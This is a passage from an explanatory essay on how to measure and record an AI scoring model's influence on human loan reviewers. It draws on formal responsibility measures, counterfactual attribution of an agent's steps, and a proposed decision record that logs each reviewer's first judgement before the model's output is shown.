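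Some research methods hide a model's influence when it pushes people away from its advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analysed some studies that had recorded no first decision. For these, it inferred how often people accepted AI advice by comparing them with a group that had received none. When people had moved away from the advice, it counted their acceptance as zero. That makes sense for measuring acceptance, but it leaves out the model's influence on those people.

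A first judgement is much better evidence in Reed's case. If L. Chen entered "approve", saw the score and then refused Reed, the score is the obvious explanation, though Chen might have noticed a problem on a second reading anyway.

### Formal measures of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2003) defines a factor's degree of responsibility for a single outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to change sides before any one vote was decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. A factor that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

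The independent reviewers behave as if they ignore the model, so its degree of responsibility for their refusals is 0. The influenced reviewers mostly refuse an applicant if either the model or their own judgement favours refusal. The model's degree of responsibility is 1 for the 130 people they would otherwise have approved. It is 1/2 for the 155 people whom both the model and the reviewer would have refused, because the model's recommendation would decide the outcome only if the reviewer's own judgement changed.

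The counterfactual contribution for those 155 people is zero, since the reviewers would have refused them anyway. A bank that wants to know how many refusals it would avoid by removing the model needs this measure. The degree of responsibility shows that the recommendation alone would also have been enough to refuse them.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility somebody should have expected given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Both definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, so neither is a complete account of moral responsibility.

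Their method assumes that the investigator already knows how the outcome depends on each factor. Election rules provide this for a vote, but the ordinary record of a loan decision leaves it out.

A measure by Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, needs less information. It uses entropy, the standard mathematical measure of uncertainty:

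> human responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the human's decision, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the model output is known. Human responsibility is 0 if the output completely predicts the decision and 1 if it doesn't help predict the decision at all.

For the 1,000 loan applications, H(X) is about 0.869 and H(X|Y) about 0.129, so human responsibility is about 0.15. The formula uses only the model outputs and the final decisions, so it gives 0.15 in both worlds. This figure reasonably describes how little the reviewers' decisions add to the model's, but it would be unfair to tell the independent reviewers that they contributed only 15% to decisions they would have made anyway.

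The measure is more useful for designing a system. Douer and Meyer had 60 students sort rectangles into long and short ones with the help of a classifier. When students who were poor at the task had an accurate classifier, human responsibility would have been 12% under the best strategy, but it measured 46%. These students relied too much on their own judgment and would have done better by following the classifier, so more human influence is not always an improvement.

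### When a measured effect of zero is misleading

Mahale compares ways to measure how much one step of an AI agent affected its decision. An investigator changes what that step did and works out how the result would have differed. The answer depends on what happens to the later steps:

- **The marginal total effect** lets the later steps run again with fresh randomness.
- **The total effect with common random numbers** lets the later steps respond to the change, but with the same random draws as in the original run.
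- **The direct effect** keeps the later steps exactly as they were.

Mahale tests these on an artificial chain of four steps. A retrieval step produces a 1 or a 0. A later action step copies that value nine times out of ten and otherwise produces the opposite value. The result is the average of the retrieval and action values. The other two steps, one before the retrieval and one after it, do nothing.

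Rerunning the chain from the first idle step with fresh randomness also redraws the retrieval, so the idle step appears to have the same effect as the retrieval. A bank that reran its agent and got a different answer could therefore attribute the change to a step that did nothing. Using common random numbers fixes this by giving both idle steps an effect of exactly zero, but the retrieval sometimes has a measured effect of zero as well.

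| What happens | Retrieval | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action copies the retrieval | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same run, with the retrieval changed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The action does the opposite | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Same run, with the retrieval changed | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Same run, with the retrieval changed and the action held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the one run in ten where the action does the opposite, changing the retrieval leaves the result at ½, so its total effect is zero. It still did something, because the result drops to 0 if the action stays fixed. The retrieval affects the result directly and through the action, and here the two effects cancel out. (Mahale gives the direct effect as 0.25 and not ½ because the method redraws the retrieval at random, which changes it only half of the time.)

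The two effects cancel exactly only if they have equal weight, and Mahale does not know how common this is in real systems. But something similar could happen with a loan application. A low score might make Chen wary of Reed and also prompt the bank to ask for more payslips, which reassure Chen. Reed could then get the same decision she would have got without the score, even though the score affected how Chen reached it.

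Mahale also compares two ways of picking the most important step. Picking the step where the outcome became fixed gave the action in all 60 test runs. Picking the step with the largest total effect, measured with common random numbers, gave the retrieval in 52 of them. A decision record that names the person who signed is closer to the first approach. UnitedHealth's patients ask whether a prediction led to the end of their coverage, which is closer to the second.

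These methods work on software because an investigator can replay it with the same random draws. An investigator cannot replay Chen's judgement this way, so for the human part of a decision the bank has to rely on first judgements and comparisons between groups.

### Applications that no person sees

The example so far assumes that reviewers see every application. Suppose instead 1,400 people applied, and the model rejected 400 before the other 1,000 reached a reviewer. Even with independent reviewers and a switching rate of zero, 400 of the bank's 690 refusals, or 58%, would have come from the model alone.

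The reviewers' records would not show this. The bank would have to count everyone who applied and record which applications the model removed. To estimate the model's counterfactual contribution, the bank could send reviewers a random sample of the removed applications without telling them which ones the model had removed.

BancaMia shows how early screening can distort the figures, although loan officers did the screening there. Committees without a score refused only 0.3% of the applications they decided, but the officers had already dropped the applicants they thought unsuitable, and the bank discarded the information about those people. Someone who saw only the committees' records would think BancaMia lent to almost everyone.

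### A minimum record

James Alan Miller, writing for TechTarget, distinguishes an audit trail, which shows what happened and when, from a "decision trail", which also includes what the reviewer actually saw and what they accepted, rejected or edited. The measures above suggest a fairly short version. This is how it might look for Reed:

| Field | Invented entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
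| Model output as shown | "Score 184, cut-off 200. Recommend refusal" | What Chen knew about the model's view |
| Model version | Scorecard 7.2 | Whether a faulty version affected her |
| Time shown | 10:14 | Whether Chen's first judgement really came first |
| Unaided judgement, where taken | 10:12, approve | What Chen thought without the score |
| Final decision | 10:19, refuse, L. Chen | Whether Chen switched |
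| Reason for departure | "Score led me to recheck her cards. Two missed payments in May" | Whether the model had drawn attention to something real |

The record should include the model's output as the reviewer saw it, because a reviewer may see only a red flag even when the model produced a detailed score. If the software showed nothing, or the bank deliberately hid the output, the record should note this and the hidden output should be kept separately. An application that the model removed also needs an entry, with "none" for the human decision.

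"Departure" should cover departing from one's own first judgement as well as from the model. Reviewers then have to write an explanation however they resolve a disagreement, so deferring to the model is no easier than overriding it. On the 1,000 applications, this would require at most 20 explanations from the independent reviewers and 150 from the influenced ones.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a similar record for research projects, reporting which decisions came from the human and which from the AI. It would also freeze the list of claims before any checking software runs, so that nobody can quietly swap a claim for an easier one. Locking a reviewer's first judgement before the model's output appears would likewise prevent the reviewer from quietly changing it afterwards.

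If an agent produced the output, an investigator may also want to know which steps affected it. Mahale sets out 12 requirements for this, in three levels. The first level lets the investigator reconstruct the order of the steps and what each received and produced. The second lets them change one step and replay the rest, which requires saved random draws, hardware and software details, and a copy of any outside information the agent read. The third adds rules on how long to keep the record, who holds each part of it, and how to report uncertain results.

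Most monitoring software already reaches the first level, according to Mahale, but measuring a step's effect requires the second. Making the random draws reproducible takes no extra effort when a developer designs the system, but is impossible afterwards. Saving the probabilities from which the model chose each piece of its output takes the most resources. No company has tried to meet the full specification, so the effort and resources needed are estimates. Mahale also cites a 2026 survey of research on tracing AI agents, which found no agreed definitions for measures of how well a trace captures what an agent did. That survey covers research methods, not the records that banks or hospitals keep.

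### Objections to keeping it

Asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation takes time. In an online experiment reported in *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), people averaged 9.89 seconds per task when they answered before seeing the recommendation and 5.03 seconds when they saw it immediately. Doubling the time spent on every loan would be hard to justify, but reviewers could give a first judgement on only some applications. If a review normally takes five minutes, doubling that for 100 applications out of 1,000 would add about eight hours to roughly 83 hours of work. The real figure is probably lower, since a reviewer has to read the file only once. The other fields take little extra work to record because the software already has most of them.

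If the model is good, withholding its output means that some people get a worse decision. This may be acceptable for a small loan, but it is much harder to defend in breast screening, where AI-supported reading found more cancers than standard reading. A hospital would do better to record a first judgement and then show the output, so that every patient still benefits from it.

The record would let a manager see how fast each reviewer works and how often they switch to the model's answer. If the manager set a target for switching, reviewers would adjust their first answers to meet it, and the measure would become useless. A bank could reduce this risk by reporting results for teams and keeping individual entries out of performance reviews, but being watched would still affect how reviewers work. BancaMia's committees worked differently when they merely expected a score, so reviewers may take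 more care than usual over a first judgement if they know somebody will examine it.

The reason Chen records may be invented, because Chen may not know why the score was persuasive or may prefer a respectable reason to the true one. The reason is therefore the least reliable field in the record, and it doesn't prove what Chen was thinking. Some reasons can still be checked. For example, a reviewer can check whether Reed's file shows two missed payments in May. The switching rate and the withholding trial do not depend on the recorded reasons.

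**Anchoring.** People may stick to their first answer because they have committed to it. Asking reviewers for a first answer could therefore reduce the model's influence in the sampled cases, and the bank would underestimate its influence elsewhere. A bank can check for this with BancaMia's three procedures, by comparing the final decisions reviewers make when they see the output from the start with those they make after a first judgement. At BancaMia, loan amounts and default rates did not differ between the two. But its score used only information the committees already had, so a model with new information might produce a different result.

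**Privacy.** The bank would be keeping one more opinion about Reed, and more data about Chen. Mahale wants institutions to keep execution records for as long as the technical documentation, which is ten years under the EU AI Act, but has not analysed whether this is compatible with the GDPR's limits on storing personal data. It would make more sense to keep the minimum record for as long as somebody can challenge the decision. For Reed that is generally five years, much longer than her bank has to keep the file now. The bank could delete the names from its trial data much sooner.

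Legal exposure is the objection most likely to stop a bank from keeping such a record. An entry showing that Chen wanted to approve Reed until the score appeared would be very useful to Reed's lawyer. Hospitals have a similar reason to delete a model's marks on a scan.

The record could also protect the bank. In both worlds, reviewers refuse 95% of the people the model recommends refusing, and a European court might well call that "almost all cases" under the SCHUFA judgment. Independent reviewers could show that they had reached those decisions themselves only if they had recorded their first judgements.

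A bank does not know whether its reviewers follow the model until it measures, and a bank that suspects they do has a good reason not to measure. If keeping the record were voluntary, probably only banks that expected a favourable result would keep it. A banking supervisor that wanted to know how much models influence lending would have to require every bank to record, for a random sample of applications, what reviewers decided before they saw the model's output.
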